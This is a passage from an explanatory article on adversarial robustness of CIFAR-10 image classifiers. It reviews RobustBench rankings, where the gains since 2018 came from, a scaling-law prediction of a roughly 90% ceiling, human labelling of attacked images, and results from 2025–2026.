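| Leading entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Curvature penalty, 2019 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
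| Network trained for proofs, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| k-Winners Take All, 2020 | 79.28% | 7.40% |
| Jacobian regularisation, 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Mądry and colleagues first reported 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so later attacks have lowered the figure by less than two points. Many researchers tested new attacks on this network, and by 2021 the results of the two strongest differed by only 0.03 points. Without a proof, this is about as much reassurance as attacks can give. Croce and colleagues caution that some attacks may now be overfitted to this network.

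A fall of two points is also large enough to change a ranking. Several improvements published since 2018 are smaller than half a point, so testing one of two networks with a slightly weaker attack could reverse their ranking.

Of the defences proposed between 2015 and 2017, only PGD training is in the ranking. Parseval networks would meet the entry rules but would probably score close to zero, since Lassance's Parseval network kept 1.72% accuracy under PGD with a budget less than a third of the ranking's.

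The Jacobian-regularised network is a more recent example of a defence that shapes gradients without training on strong attacks. Its designers trained it so that its input gradients would resemble real images, and reported 15.5% accuracy under attack. Other entries of this general kind have 1.35%, 0.28% and 0.00%. The curvature penalty is an important exception, with 38.50%, about three points less than its designers reported. It discourages the gradient from changing close to each training image, which makes it harder for a network to be flat at the image and steep beside it.

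The network trained to be provably robust has a robust accuracy between 32.24%, the share of test images proved safe, and 32.64%, the share still classified correctly under attack. Its clean accuracy is less than half that of an ordinary network.

### Where the gains since 2018 came from

The leading entry is almost 30 points more robust than Mądry's network. The two differ in data, network and training method, so the overall gain cannot show how much each change contributed. Comparing pairs of similar entries gives a better idea. Below, WideResNet-34-10 is a residual network with 34 layers, ten times as wide as the standard design.

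| What changed | What stayed roughly the same | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2018 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 44.04% → 58.04% |
| Extra training images | WideResNet-70-16, 2020 method | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Network size, 28-10 to 70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 63.38% → 66.10% |
| Training loss | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31% → 67.73% |
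| Redesigned network | 50 million synthetic images, similar training | 70.69% → 71.07% |

Better training of the same kind of network accounts for about half of the total gain. The 2022 method combined several changes, and the table doesn't show how much each one contributed. TRADES had already reached 53.08% with this network, at a very slightly smaller budget. Croce and colleagues list early stopping and weight averaging among the improvements common to the best entries. When they wrote, those entries were all still variants of PGD training.

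Most of the other half depends on extra images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and networks trained on attacked images overfit them badly. Researchers first added real photographs from outside the dataset, then pictures from image generators. The quality of the added images matters as well as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images kept 63.38% accuracy under attack, while one trained in 2023 with 20 million images from a better generator kept 67.31%. The training settings also differed, so the better generator may not explain the whole gain.

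Larger networks seem to help mainly when there is enough data. Without extra images, the 2020 method gave 56.82% on a WideResNet-34-20 and 57.14% on a WideResNet-70-16. With 100 million synthetic images, replacing a small 18-layer network with a WideResNet-28-10 added almost five points, and moving up to a WideResNet-70-16 added nearly three more.

The gains in the last two rows of the table are small by comparison. Results can easily vary by a few tenths of a point between training runs, and the ranking lists only one figure per network, so either gain could be due to chance.

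### The predicted ceiling

The leading entry comes from a study that tried to predict how much further this approach can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas such as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

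where L is a test loss that combines clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the full formula, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The formulas were useful at the scale of the experiments. They implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They set their record of 73.71% with a WideResNet-94-16 and 300 million synthetic images.

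The long-range prediction is much less favourable, with accuracy under attack levelling off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. On 25,000 leading graphics processors of 2024, this would take some 3,000 years.

An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude depends heavily on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues used three formulas, which disagree even at much smaller scales. For one set of synthetic images, a power law with no constant term predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. The other two put the lowest loss achievable with any amount of computation at 0.55 and 0.56. The ceiling therefore results partly from choosing a formula with a minimum loss. The conclusion that more computation alone brings slow progress is better supported.

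### How well people do on the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people could classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked version of each image, then the clean version. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked versions right. If people also got right the 7,371 images that the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

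The team used the answers from the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the object in their label. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Benchmarks rest on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer, which seems to be false for these images. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%.

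The agreement between 90.46% and the ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, because three researchers from one team are a small and unusual sample. The images were designed to fool one network, and an attack on a different network would produce different images. Even by the team's own count, the network misclassified 1,902 images that were still recognisable, which is almost a fifth of the test set and most of the network's failures.

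Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared networks with people in another way. They started from random noise and changed it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. From many such images, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the network's "cat" images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower estimates, but even the best were far above the figure for real photographs.

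The method may account for part of this result. The search starts from random noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is easy to fool, the search stops close to the starting noise, so the count is almost automatically high. The exact count does not affect the finding that the most robust networks still confidently label images unlike any photograph of the class.

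### Results from 2025 and 2026

The scaling study covered only WideResNets, so results from other designs help test whether its findings hold more widely. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers with TRADES and 50 million synthetic images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Their largest network reached 74.94% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy, both higher than the leading entry in RobustBench's April 2026 ranking.

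Transformers depend even more on added data. A smaller transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images had 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Its accuracy was 73.77% when 90% of the training images were synthetic and 73.56% when all of them were.

The new design contributed less than readers might infer from the headline figure. After 2,000 training passes, the smaller transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack and the larger one 72.17%, compared with 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16 trained for as long on the same synthetic images. Training the larger transformer five times as long added 2.8 points. Bartoldson and colleagues had trained their network for equally long, on more varied and slightly better images, and the transformer still beat it by 1.2 points. A gain of this size fits the prediction of slow progress but is little evidence for or against a ceiling 15 points higher.

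*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, June 2026) describes a defence that adds random noise to the image before classification, then smooths it repeatedly with a filter that averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. The paper reports that this method, combined with adversarial training, reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack with about a third of the computation used to train the leading entry.

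Under the version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, accuracy was 73.00%, slightly below the leading entry. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 90.12%. A smaller network's accuracy dropped more, from 67.24% to 62.36%. RobustBench's rules exclude the method because its noise is random at test time. Stalder and colleagues designed an attack that gets around the filter, and the method still improved robustness against it. But some of the apparent gains at larger budgets disappeared, and they suspect gradient masking at those budgets. The method may save computation, but 73.00% is a less certain upper bound than the figure for a deterministic network.

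### Beyond one budget on CIFAR-10

Accuracy under attack is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the largest transformer had 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% accuracy under attack at 8/255. ImageNet benchmarks use a budget of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-100 and a quarter of the largest in the 2017 contest. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, an adversarially trained ImageNet network was 27.6% accurate under attack. By 2024 the best networks, all transformers, had reached about 60%, still roughly 20 points below their clean accuracy.

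RobustBench tests each network with the kind of change it was trained to resist. It has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, where the best transformer reached 86.06%. A high place in one ranking is no evidence of how a network would do in the other. Mądry's MNIST network was robust to ℓ∞ changes, but altering a few pixels made it misclassify images. Croce and colleagues list changes to a few pixels, adversarial patches and combinations of norms as possible additions to the benchmark, which originally included none of them.

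Average accuracy can also hide poor results on individual classes. Croce and colleagues found that ℓ∞-robust networks did much worse on deer than on most other CIFAR-10 classes.

An ordinary network can outperform adversarially trained ones when the changes to an image are visible. In an example published with the benchmark's software, Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network, which scores 0% in the main ranking, classified 74.4% of the foggy images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixel noise.
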